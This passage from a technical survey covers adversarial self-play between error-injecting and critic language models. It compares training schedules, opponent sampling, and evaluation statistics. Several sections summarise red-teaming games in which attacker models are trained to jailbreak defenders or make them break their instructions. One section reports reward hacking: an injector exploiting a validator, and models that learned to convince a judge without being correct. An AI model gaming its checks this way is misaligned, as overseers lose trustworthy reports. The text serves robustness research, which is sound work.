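| Ten-step turns, attacker trained first | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| One-step turns, attacker trained first | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Ten-step turns, attacker not trained first | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

Turn length made little difference compared with the variation between runs. The attacker's head start seems to have mattered more, though those results are also noisy. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. An injector probably faces a similar disadvantage at the start, since it has to make a real error and hide it. But too much of a head start can hurt, as Anil and colleagues found in the image task, where training the prover to convergence before the game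 made the results worse.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) update the attacker and defender concurrently rather than in turns. They argue that taking turns is inefficient and can be unstable. One-step turns are close to concurrent training, and they did no better than ten-step turns in the comparison above, so choosing between concurrent updates and turns this short may not matter much.

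Tava gives the attacker two training jobs for every one of the defender's, each with up to 64 optimizer steps. Over 12 rounds, the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from 4.2% to 40.1%, and the share of its groups with a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. The schedule let an attacker that began far behind catch up, but the attacker was also the larger model, and no run tested another ratio, so it is unclear how much the extra jobs contributed.

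### Relative size

Making one model larger gives it an advantage that lasts for the whole game. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the computation used to pretrain it. Training behaved similarly when the verifier used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computation. When the verifier used 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the two used equal computation, the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds.

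They suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They also acknowledge that poor training settings could explain both failures. The middle range doesn't necessarily apply to critics, because the game was also meant to produce solutions that a weak verifier could follow. SPC and APRM both improved their critics using an injector and critic of equal size.

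Juneja and colleagues tried every combination of 8-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models as injector and critic in APRM. They measured the critic by how accurately other models solved problems with its help. Accuracy was lowest when both models were small and about 3.8 points higher when both were large. Enlarging the injector helped more than enlarging the critic, which they attribute to the larger injector producing a broader range of errors.

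But the smaller model was Llama 3.1 and the larger one was Llama 2, which is older and weaker at mathematics despite its size. The result might therefore reflect the kinds of mistakes the models make more than their difference in strength. A better test would compare two sizes from the same generation.

In red-teaming, Bullwinkel and colleagues did use one generation. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced successful attacks on the trained defender from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. But the share of harmless, attack-like requests that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. If the same happened in a critic game, a larger injector would raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

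### Limiting how far and how narrowly a player moves

Many systems add terms to a player's objective that restrain it regardless of how it is doing in the game. In APRM, each player maximizes

average reward − τ · KL(π‖π₀) + c · H(π)

where π is the set of probabilities the player assigns to its possible outputs, and π₀ is the same for its starting model. The *KL divergence*, KL(π‖π₀), is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart, so this term pulls the player back toward its starting point. The *entropy*, H(π), is higher when the player spreads its probability over many outputs, so this term rewards variety. Juneja and colleagues set both τ and c to 0.01.

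They prove that with the KL term, the best strategy against a fixed opponent gives some probability to every output the starting model could produce. From this they conclude that the injector can't collapse onto a few errors, but those probabilities can still be tiny. If two errors were equally likely at the start and one now earns 0.1 more reward on average, the best strategy with the KL term alone produces the higher-reward error e^(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000, times as often. With the entropy term as well, the ratio is e^(0.1/0.02), or about 150. Training may stop long before it reaches this optimum, but at these settings the terms can do more to slow a collapse than to rule it out.

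A developer could also balance the players with the KL term, by raising τ for the one that is ahead. For a critic, a higher τ preserves the starting model's bad habits along with its good ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flags most correct steps, and a strong pull toward it would make that habit harder to unlearn.

The pull helps keep an injector's text natural, but it also limits the search for new errors. Paulus and colleagues note that wider exploration by their attacker would make the defender more robust, but the space of possible text is too large to search, so they keep the attacker close to readable language.

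APRM also uses a *game-aware optimizer*, which accounts for the fact that each player's opponent is also changing. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize the product xy, while the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take ordinary gradient steps of size η at the same time, they spiral away from that point, with their distance from it growing by a factor of √(1 + η²) each step. APRM's optimizer, optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), follows twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In this example, the players then spiral inward if η is small enough.

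Juneja and colleagues removed the entropy term and OGDA separately and together. They used each resulting critic to guide GPT-OSS-20B, which proposes up to five candidates for each step of a solution:

| Training | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| Without the entropy term | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% | 80.9% |
| Without OGDA | 84.6% | 67.9% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
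| Without either | 83.6% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 78.4% |

The overall figures are about half a point higher than the plain averages of the three columns, but this doesn't affect the drops. Removing both safeguards causes a 6.8-point drop, much less than the 10.3-point sum of the separate drops, so the two seem to do partly the same job. The KL term stayed in place throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes.

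On the same three benchmarks, removing either the entropy term or OGDA eliminated APRM's advantage over the strongest rival critic, ReST-MCTS, which trains on data from a tree search and has no adversarial injector. The unweighted average is 84.7% for full APRM and 81.3% for ReST-MCTS. APRM's average falls to 80.4% without the entropy term and 78.7% without OGDA. Juneja and colleagues don't give error bars, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

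It is also unclear whether OGDA helped by anticipating the opponent. The opponent is frozen during each five-step turn, so most pairs of successive gradients differ only because the player itself has moved and the examples have changed. Anil and colleagues chose ordinary optimizers with alternating updates, citing evidence that these perform about as well as more sophisticated methods in adversarial games. A developer might therefore start with ordinary optimizers and try OGDA if the players keep circling.

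Juneja and colleagues report that APRM beats ReST-MCTS by an average of 3.4 points across five mathematics benchmarks and four solvers. Some of their averages don't match the individual scores, and weighting every benchmark equally gives a gain of 2.3 points. When APRM's critic supplied the rewards for training Gemma-3-12B, the model reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% when it was rewarded only for correct final answers. APRM took 72 hours of GPU time to train, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

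The paper also contains a theorem that the game converges quickly to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The theorem covers an idealized game with exact gradients and *strong monotonicity*, a condition under which the players' combined updates always pull them toward the same point. Juneja and colleagues derive this condition from the KL and entropy terms, which make each player's own objective well behaved. Those terms are enough when the players' rewards cancel out exactly, but APRM's rewards don't, and terms as weak as 0.01 may not compensate. The researchers also say they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice. Even reaching an equilibrium wouldn't guarantee a useful detection rate, because the critic can catch everything at equilibrium.

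### One model or two

Each side's learning speed is easier to control when the injector and critic have separate weights. If one model plays both roles, as in SSR, the developer can still vary how many examples of each role go into a batch, but can't freeze or reset one role alone, or give it a larger model. Sharing weights does save memory, and practice at inserting errors may help the model find them.

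Paulus and colleagues argue against using one model as both attacker and defender in red-teaming. They expect the two objectives to interfere with each other, perhaps producing an attacker that is too safe or a defender that refuses everything. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is by definition unsafe as a defender. This last argument doesn't apply to critics, because being able to write a faulty proof doesn't make a model worse at checking one, but the two objectives could still interfere.

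In the game run by Kirchner and colleagues, the helpful and sneaky provers share weights, which may have affected how each role learned. The helpful role's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because of the sharing. The sneaky role took longer to succeed in later rounds. Sharing could also have caused this, so the team trained separate sneaky provers against the saved verifiers. These provers also took longer against later verifiers, which supports the view that the verifier had become more robust.

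Published red-teaming results appear to favor separate models. Bullwinkel and colleagues list a HarmBench attack success rate of 16.8% against the defender from Self-RedTeam, which uses shared weights, and 4.7% against the defender that Paulus and colleagues trained with separate models. The two systems also use different rewards and training algorithms, so weight sharing may explain only part of the gap.

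A developer with limited memory can still pace the two players separately by keeping one frozen base model and training an adapter for each role, with its own learning rate, step count and resets. The developer can also switch off the adapters to recover the starting model needed for the KL term, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, instead of storing another copy. The two players would have to be the same size, but the developer could still use every other method of pacing them.

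## Choosing which opponents each side meets

A developer can change which versions of the injector and critic train against each other instead of changing how fast they learn. Most runs save checkpoints anyway, so an easier opponent is available without extra training. SPC used the initial critic as the easier opponent in its successful second round.

*Checkpoint mixing* means training a player against saved earlier versions of its opponent as well as the current one. Older checkpoints are usually weaker, so they help balance the two sides only when the losing side trains against them. If the critic is ahead, the injector can learn more from training against older critics. Training the critic on errors from older injectors would tend to make its task even easier, but it can keep the critic from forgetting how to catch those errors.

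### Forgetting and going in circles

A critic that meets only the newest injector practices only on the errors that this injector favors. Suppose an injector relies on sign errors until the critic learns to catch them, then switches to misread conditions. If the critic gradually loses its ability to catch sign errors, the injector can return to them and succeed again. Both keep improving against their latest opponent, but neither is better overall after a full cycle.

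*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes a standard remedy called *fictitious self-play*, in which a player adapts to the average of all its opponents' past versions. The injector then gains little by returning to sign errors, because the critic has kept training on them. The average can weight all past versions equally or give recent ones more weight.

In a two-player zero-sum game, equal weighting makes the mixture of all versions converge to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't extend to the last critic alone, which is normally all a developer deploys, or to a system like APRM, whose rewards don't sum to zero.

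Such circles can be common, as they were in the training of AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top human league in the strategy video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training main agents alongside *exploiters*, extra agents meant to find weaknesses. Among all the saved players, about three million rock-paper-scissors circles involved an exploiter, but only about 200 were among main agents alone. The main agents had trained against past opponents throughout. How often injectors and critics would circle without such training is an open question.

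### From the newest opponent to the whole history

The simplest option is to use only the newest opponent, which requires no storage and keeps every contest relevant to the current game, but risks producing a player that can beat only a narrow range of opponents. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Programs optimized against a single opponent collectively beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%. When each new program had to face all previous champions, later programs did better against the human-written ones, which were never used in training. The language model's weights stayed fixed while it rewrote the programs, so this is only an analogy for training a critic.

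Uniform sampling gives every saved version the same share of contests, so each version's share shrinks as the pool grows. With 20 versions, the newest opponent gets only 5% of the contests. Vinyals and colleagues also found that uniform sampling wasted many games on opponents that the current agent beat almost every time. In group-based training, those contests would mostly produce silent groups.

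Reserving a fixed majority of contests for the current opponent avoids this dilution. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. The agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. They worried that the agent might forget how to play against other opponents, because beating the immediately preceding version requires only a narrow set of strategies.

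Within the 20%, they gave each of the N past versions a quality score q and chose version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). A new version joined the pool every ten iterations with the highest existing score. Whenever the current agent beat version i, its score changed to

qᵢ − 0.01/(N · pᵢ)

The score stayed the same if the current agent lost. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how often each version plays, so on average each score falls in proportion to how often the current agent beats that version. With four saved versions, it takes about 800 games against the pool for a version that always loses to fall one point behind one that loses half the time, which makes it 2.7 times less likely to play. With 100 versions, it takes about 20,000 games. Video-game training can easily supply that many, but SPC trained each player on only about 6,000 examples in its first round, so the scores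 would barely have moved.

The 80% figure has precedent but has not been shown to be optimal. Berner and colleagues say they set many details of the system for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

### Weighting opponents by win rate

AlphaStar chose past opponents with *prioritized fictitious self-play*. If x is the learning agent's win rate against a saved opponent, the probability of choosing that opponent is f(x) divided by the sum of f over all candidates. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions of f:

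- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors the opponents that the agent finds hardest to beat. A larger p concentrates more games on them.
- f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which favors opponents near the agent's own level.

The default was f_hard. Struggling agents used f_var instead, because an agent learns little from opponents far above its level. f_var is also the variance of a win-or-lose result, which Huang and colleagues used to justify R-Zero's target of 50%. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that OpenAI Five's scores resemble f_hard. Both favor opponents that are harder to beat.

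AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against past players chosen by win rate. They played the other 15% against past exploiters and against earlier main agents they could no longer beat.

That last group matters because f_hard is zero when the learner's win rate is 100%. An opponent that always loses gets no more games, so the learner's recorded win rate against it never changes, even if the learner later forgets how to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues ran separate evaluation games to keep the win rates current. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a system for playing a card game, uses a safeguard that takes less compute. It chooses 70% of its opponents by f_var and 30% uniformly, so every opponent keeps getting games. It estimates win rates from the last 50 games, which gives a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

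Vinyals and colleagues compared the main options in a simplified version of StarCraft training. Elo is a rating of playing strength against a fixed set of test opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over training:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 1,519 | 46% |
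| Uniform sample of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions weighted by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half newest, half weighted | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the newest version produced a strong agent, but it won slightly less than half its games against one of its predecessors. Training against only past versions prevented most of this forgetting, but the agent was much weaker after the same number of steps. Splitting training evenly between the two did at least as well as either alone on both measures. Its lead of 21 Elo points over newest-only training is tiny, so the main reason to mix is the reduced forgetting shown in the last column.

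This benefit is easy to miss with the wrong test. *Syllabus* (2024) compared newest-only, uniform and weighted sampling in a small laser-tag game and found no difference between them. But it measured success against an opponent that moved at random, which is unlikely to expose forgotten skills, and the run may have been too short to show a difference.

### An example with four saved critics

Suppose a developer has saved four critics, numbered from oldest to newest. The current injector wins 90% of contests against critic 1, 60% against critic 2, 30% against critic 3 and 10% against critic 4. The table shows how each rule would divide the injector's training contests. The last column assumes that every change is a valid error and that all eight attempts in a group meet the same critic.

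| Rule | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Injector win rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 57% |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 48% | 77% |
| 80% newest, 20% spread over the rest | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 4.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 30% | 77% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 0.7% | 10.9% | 33.3% | 55.1% | 23% | 74% |
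| f_var | 14.3% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 47% | 85% |

For f_hard with p = 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. They add up to 2.1, so critic 4 gets 0.9/2.1, or 42.9%.

Uniform sampling looks good here because only one of the four critics is easy to fool. If the pool also contained eight older critics that the injector beat 99% of the time, uniform sampling would give critics 2 and 3 a combined share of only 17% of the contests, while f_var would still give them 63%.

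AlphaStar handled almost the same situation by letting an exploiter play earlier versions of the main agents, weighted by f_var, if it won fewer than 20% of its games against the current ones. A similar rule would let the injector in this example play earlier critics. It would also apply to SPC's round-one injector, which had a 13.2% win rate against the newest critic. Either injector would return to the newest critic once it won more often.

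The attempts in a group need to face the same critic. Otherwise, an attempt can earn a higher reward just by drawing an easier opponent. Alpha-Kitten similarly keeps each opponent for 64 games in a row. A developer with enough compute for four times as many critiques could instead show every attempt to all four critics and average the results. An error that fools two of them would then earn a higher reward than one that fools only the oldest, so the injector could still learn from attempts that the newest critic catches.

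The same formulas can choose which past injectors the critic meets, with x as its detection rate against each one. f_hard is riskier for choosing injectors than for choosing critics. Suppose the critic catches 90% of one injector's errors but only 70% of another's, because many of the second injector's "errors" are harmless changes that the validator let through. f_hard would take 75% of the critic's examples from the second injector with p = 1, and 90% with p = 2. f_var would also favor the second injector, but less strongly, taking 70% of the examples from it. A developer should therefore check why the critic misses an old injector's errors before using that injector more often.

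### Several different opponents

Checkpoints from one run may be too alike to provide much variety. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in red-teaming. If the attacker settles on a few strategies, the defender learns to resist only those, and this narrow defense pushes the attacker back toward the same strategies. Saving more checkpoints would then mostly add opponents that attack in the same way.

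A population of separately trained models can provide more varied opponents. In AlphaStar's simplified experiments, adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693. Also adding exploiters trained to find weaknesses across the whole pool raised it to 1,824. These gains are large, but each required training more agents.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience with language models at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. They trained an attacker to make defender models violate their instructions, and trained the defenders to resist while completing their original tasks. In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, led it to look for each one's weaknesses. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks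 that worked on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent.

The attacker corresponds to the injector, so the closest equivalent would be an injector that faces several critics. But GPT-Red can test its attempts on the chosen defender before submitting one, to find out what that defender misses. The injectors in SPC and APRM can't do this. If an injector can't tell which critic it will face, its best strategy may be a single kind of error that fools most of them, and a population of critics would then add less variety to the errors. Telling the injector which critic it faces, or letting it try a few errors first, would bring the setup closer to GPT-Red's.

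Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against frozen defenders. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more likely to collapse onto narrow strategies. The results, which the team does not show, suggest that a changing opponent can itself encourage variety, though the run with nine frozen defenders shows that a large enough fixed population can too.

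On one task, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender, so the attacker showed little sign of forgetting. The AlphaStar agent that trained against only the newest opponents forgot much more. Perhaps large language models retain old skills better, or this task had fewer circular strategies. The defender, which corresponds to the critic, might forget even if the attacker doesn't.

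For the final run, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a suite of its past models, including GPT-5.5 and other especially robust ones. Few developers have a comparable collection, but others could use critics built on different base models, or prompt freely available models to act as critics. The prompted models need no training, but the developer would have to check their false alarm rates first, because f_hard would keep matching the injector against a critic that flags nearly everything.

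### Replaying errors instead of running old models

Checkpoint mixing takes fewer resources for the critic than for the injector. The developer can train the critic on an old injector's saved errors without running that injector again. But to train the injector against an old critic, the developer has to save the critic's weights and run it, because the old critic must judge new errors.

Juneja and colleagues train APRM's critic on errors from both the current injector and its past versions, which they say prevents forgetting. These errors make up half of the critic's training steps, and the other half are correct steps from reference solutions. Their ablations remove the entropy term and the special optimizer, but not the errors from past versions, so APRM's results don't show how much those errors contribute.

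The critic should write new critiques of the saved errors instead of training on critiques from an earlier version. Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five learned considerably more slowly when its game data was more than a few versions old.

DACE has a more elaborate way of choosing what to replay. Yu and colleagues save each successful attack with two counts, s for successes and f for failures, which start at 1 and 0. They estimate the attack's chance of success against the current defender as

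(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

At the start of each round, they multiply both counts by a factor (0.9 by default) so that old results gradually lose influence as the defender changes. They then draw a random value for each attack from the range of success rates consistent with its counts, and replay the attacks with the highest values. This favors attacks that still work but occasionally tests those with little evidence. The defender trains on the replayed attacks alongside new ones.

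To keep the collection small, they delete an attack when its estimated chance of success falls below 45% and its counts add up to more than 2. A new attack that fails in each of the next two rounds has counts of 0.81 and 1.9 and an estimated chance of 38%, so it is deleted. In a critic game, the same rule would delete an error after the critic caught it twice in a row. A critic with only a 50% chance of catching the error each time would do this one time in four, and the game would lose an error of useful difficulty. A developer could require more replays before deleting an error. Returning a few deleted errors at random would also help, because an error that never comes back can't protect against forgetting.

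### Evidence from wind-farm control

Direct comparisons of these options are rare, but *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in another field. A controller steered two simulated wind turbines using sensor readings that an adversary falsified. In the sequential version, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the pooled version, it trained against a uniform sample of all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise. In the simultaneous version, the controller and adversary learned together in one loop.

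The best sequential controller was the most robust. Under the worst attack, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines without coordinated steering, whereas a controller trained only on random noise produced 39% less. But the sequential controllers sometimes lost their ability to handle accurate readings and later regained it. The pooled controllers performed best with accurate readings and with ordinary noise in nearly every iteration, though they too began to get worse with accurate readings late in training. Simultaneous training ended with the adversary dominating the controller.

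The worst-case result is only weak evidence for using just the newest opponent, because Quick and colleagues picked the best controller from each method's whole series, which can favor a method whose results vary widely. They also warn that different random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The forgetting may be the more useful finding for critic training. Accurate sensor readings correspond to correct work, so a critic that forgot in the same way would start to raise false alarms. Past injectors can't prevent this, because they supply only errors. APRM addresses it directly by fixing the share of correct steps at half, whichever injectors supply the other half.

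### Storage, stale opponents and the current share

The weights of a critic with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Saving almost 900 critics, the number of players created in AlphaStar's training, would take about 12.6 terabytes. That is practical to store on disk, but running even four critics at once would take 56 gigabytes of GPU memory for the weights alone. Keeping the same critic for a block of contests reduces the time spent loading models. If the critics are adapters on a shared base model, each might take up only 1% as much space. Saved errors take up much less space, with 10,000 of them at 6 kilobytes each totaling 60 megabytes.

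A developer can also limit the number of saved checkpoints. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, keeps past checkpoints in a fixed number of slots and uses reservoir sampling to choose which to replace. In the usual form of this method, every checkpoint saved so far is equally likely to be in the pool, so the pool covers the whole run without growing. The pool also keeps old checkpoints that may no longer be useful.

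Old critics can teach the injector tricks that no longer work. Suppose an old critic misses 90% of sign errors, but the current one misses only 5%, while both miss 30% of misread conditions. If the injector doesn't know which critic it will face, and the old one judges a share w of its errors, a sign error wins with probability

0.9w + 0.05(1 − w)

This exceeds 30% once w is above about 29%. Beyond that point, training favors sign errors, even though the current critic catches nearly all of them. The injector then gives the current critic errors that are too easy to teach it much. The developer could drop the old critic, reduce its share, or reward the injector less for fooling it than for fooling the current critic.

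OpenAI Five and FootsiesGym both play 80% of their games against the current version, while AlphaStar's main agents played 35% in the full system. None of these figures comes from a critic game, and AlphaStar's comparison tested only shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. The 50% share worked best, so it is a reasonable starting point for an injector that is losing badly. In the example with four critics, giving half the contests to the newest critic and choosing the rest by f_var would produce an injector win rate of 29%, with 71% of groups mixed. As the injector catches up, the developer can raise the newest critic's share toward 80%.

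The critic needs old opponents for a different reason, so its mixture can follow a different schedule. When the critic is ahead, old injectors' errors are often too easy for it to learn much from, and a small share of them in the mixture should be enough to keep it in practice. If it starts missing errors that it used to catch, the developer can replay more of that kind until it catches them again.

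## Checking whether a balanced run has produced a better critic

A win rate of 50% can come from two different games. In one, the critic has an even chance of catching each error, so almost all its groups of eight contain both catches and misses. In the other, it catches half of the errors every time and never catches the rest, so every group is all catches or all misses and gives no training signal.

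The win rate is just as hard to interpret over time. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated predator and prey robots against each other. They point out that a flat score can mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast. A rising score can mean that one side has improved or that its opponent has got worse.

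### What to record

Seven measures cover most of what the win rate leaves out:

| Measure | How to compute it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate by error type | Valid errors of each type that the critic catches, divided by all valid errors of that type | A weakness hidden by the average |
| False alarm rate | Untouched correct steps that the critic flags, divided by all untouched correct steps it judges | A critic that catches more only by flagging more |
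| Share of silent groups | Silent groups divided by all groups, with all-caught and all-missed groups counted separately | Errors that are trivial or impossible |
| Invalid share of injector wins | Changes that turn out not to be errors when a person reads 50 randomly chosen wins, divided by 50 | An injector that exploits the validator |
| Variety of flaws | Share of errors of each type, and average distance between their *embeddings*, numerical representations that place similar texts close together | One narrow trick |
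| Cross-play | Win rate of every saved injector against every saved critic | Forgetting and going in circles |
| Accuracy on natural errors | Detection and false alarm rates on human-annotated work that played no part in training | Progress that exists only inside the game |

A fixed test set makes the first two measures comparable from one check to the next. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, has a useful design. It includes a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms and three copies with four errors each, so that every combination of four error types and three severities appears once per paper. With 15 papers in a field, each combination has only about 15 errors. If a reviewer caught nine of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 80%. The researchers also warn that their errors may not match the mix that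 occurs naturally, and that a "subtle" error of one type may be easier to find than a "subtle" error of another.

Reading a sample of the outputs that earned the injector a reward can expose a failure that isn't visible in the reward figures. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find claims that a source document doesn't support, against a generator that writes such claims. When they removed the checks on whether a claim was really unsupported, all 500 test responses earned the generator a reward, and the average reward was 1.0. The team read ten of these responses and found no unsupported claims. With the checks in place, 91 responses earned a reward, the average reward was 0.288, and nine of the ten rewarded responses that the team read did contain unsupported claims. (The reward formula in the paper can't exceed 0.9, so the 1.0 may come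 from a different version.) Ten examples are enough to expose a collapse like this, but not to measure a moderate rate of undeserved rewards, since nine out of ten is consistent with a true share of valid responses anywhere from 60% to 98%.

A second model can help with the reading if it forms its own view first. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models to satisfy a judge that had no answer key. The share of grade-school math answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, scored with a key neither model saw, stayed near 20%. Telling the judge to recompute each answer helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. A model that checks injector wins should likewise work out the step itself before judging the altered version.

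In cross-play, a developer runs every saved injector against every saved critic, including pairs that never met in training. An improving critic should catch more errors than its predecessors did, against both old and new injectors. If it gains against the newest injector but loses ground against older ones, the injector and critic may be cycling through old strategies. The full grid of results is more useful than a count of wins. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498, where the second still beats the first. The grid should also list each critic's false alarm rate, since flagging more steps would improve a critic's results against every injector.

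Natural errors should come from several sources, because a critic can improve on one and get worse on another. Yang and colleagues trained one detector for two rounds against a generator that never adapted. In the second round, the detector's average score across 11 human-annotated test sets fell from 83.3 to 73.6. Its score fell from 76.7 to 58.1 on one set but only from 89.0 to 87.9 on another, so a team using only the latter would have seen almost no decline. Choi and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by testing repairs on the same 127 programming tasks with bugs from four origins. They used a separate set of 81 tasks to choose which checkpoint to test, which matters because a test set that repeatedly guides such choices gradually becomes part of training.

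It can also help to keep the injector from using one type of error during training, then test whether the critic catches that type anyway. Wallace and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5.6. They kept all coding-agent tasks and the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks out of its adversarial training and used both for evaluation.

### How much a win rate can move by chance

Published evaluations of language models often lack error bars, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out. For a win rate, the *Wilson interval* is a good choice. If the injector wins a share p of n independent contests, the 95% interval is

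[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 200 contests, it gives:

| Injector wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 26 | 13% | 9.0% to 18.4% |
| 60 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% |

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when the win rate p is near 0 or 1, as it is in a lopsided game. For two wins out of 200 it gives −0.4% to 2.4%, and for no wins it gives an interval of zero width. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative.

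A change between two checks is even noisier, because both measurements vary. When the rates are near 50%, two separate samples of 200 have to differ by about ten points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a five-point change takes about 770 contests at each check. Rates for single error types are even less precise, because the 200 errors are split among five types. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a detection rate of 88% on 30 errors has a Wilson interval of 72% to 96%.

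These intervals assume that the contests are independent. Suppose the 200 contests are eight critiques of each of 25 errors, and the critic catches each error in all eight critiques or in none. There are only 25 independent results, and the interval around 50% widens to between 32% and 68%. A developer can avoid overstating the precision by counting one critique per error and using the other seven only to find silent groups.

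Testing both critics on the same errors reduces the noise in the comparison. Suppose the old critic catches 140 of 200 errors and the new one catches 154, a difference of seven points. If we treat the results as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2 to 16 points, which includes no improvement. But if the new critic catches 24 errors that the old one misses, and misses 10 that the old one catches, the paired interval is 1 to 13 points.

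### Catching more errors by flagging more

SPC's results on PRM800K show how misleading the detection rate can be by itself. Chen and colleagues report the critic's recall separately for wrong steps, which is its detection rate, and for correct steps, which is the share it accepts:

| Critic | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | False alarm rate | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
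| Before the game | 74.2% | 67.8% | 32.2% | 42.0 |
| After round one | 86.1% | 59.4% | 40.6% | 45.5 |
| After round two | 76.9% | 74.8% | 25.2% | 51.7 |

The last column is zero for a critic that flags correct and wrong steps equally often, however many it flags. In the first round, it rose by 3.5 points while the detection rate rose by 11.9. In the second round, the detection rate fell by 9.2 points, but the false alarm rate fell by 15.4. A developer who tracked only detection would have concluded that the second round undid most of the first round's progress, and would have kept the round-one critic.

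The first round probably did teach the critic something. If the initial critic had randomly flagged 12% of the steps it would otherwise have accepted, its false alarm rate would have risen to 40.6% and its detection rate to only 77.4%. If it had instead flagged the steps it rated most suspicious until it reached the same false alarm rate, detection might have risen to about 81%, assuming that its suspicion scores for correct and wrong steps follow normal curves of equal width. The actual detection rate after the round was 86.1%. By that estimate, flagging more steps could account for a little over half of the apparent gain.

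How much false alarms matter also depends on how common errors are. Half of the steps in this test are wrong. If only one step in 20 were wrong, 10.8% of the initial critic's flags would be right, compared with 10.0% after the first round and 13.8% after the second. Someone reviewing every flag would be slightly worse off with the round-one critic than with the original.

On DeltaBench, the critic improved over the two rounds, but its detection rate alone would have made it look worse. That rate fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, while the false alarm rate fell further, from 54.1% to 31.8%, so the difference between them more than doubled, from 9.9 to 21.0 points. A combined score can also hide how poorly a critic detects errors. One process reward model averaged 58.5% on DeltaBench, almost the same as the 58.8% of SPC's round-one critic, but it caught only 26.8% of the errors, compared with 49.3%.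 Every report should therefore include both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

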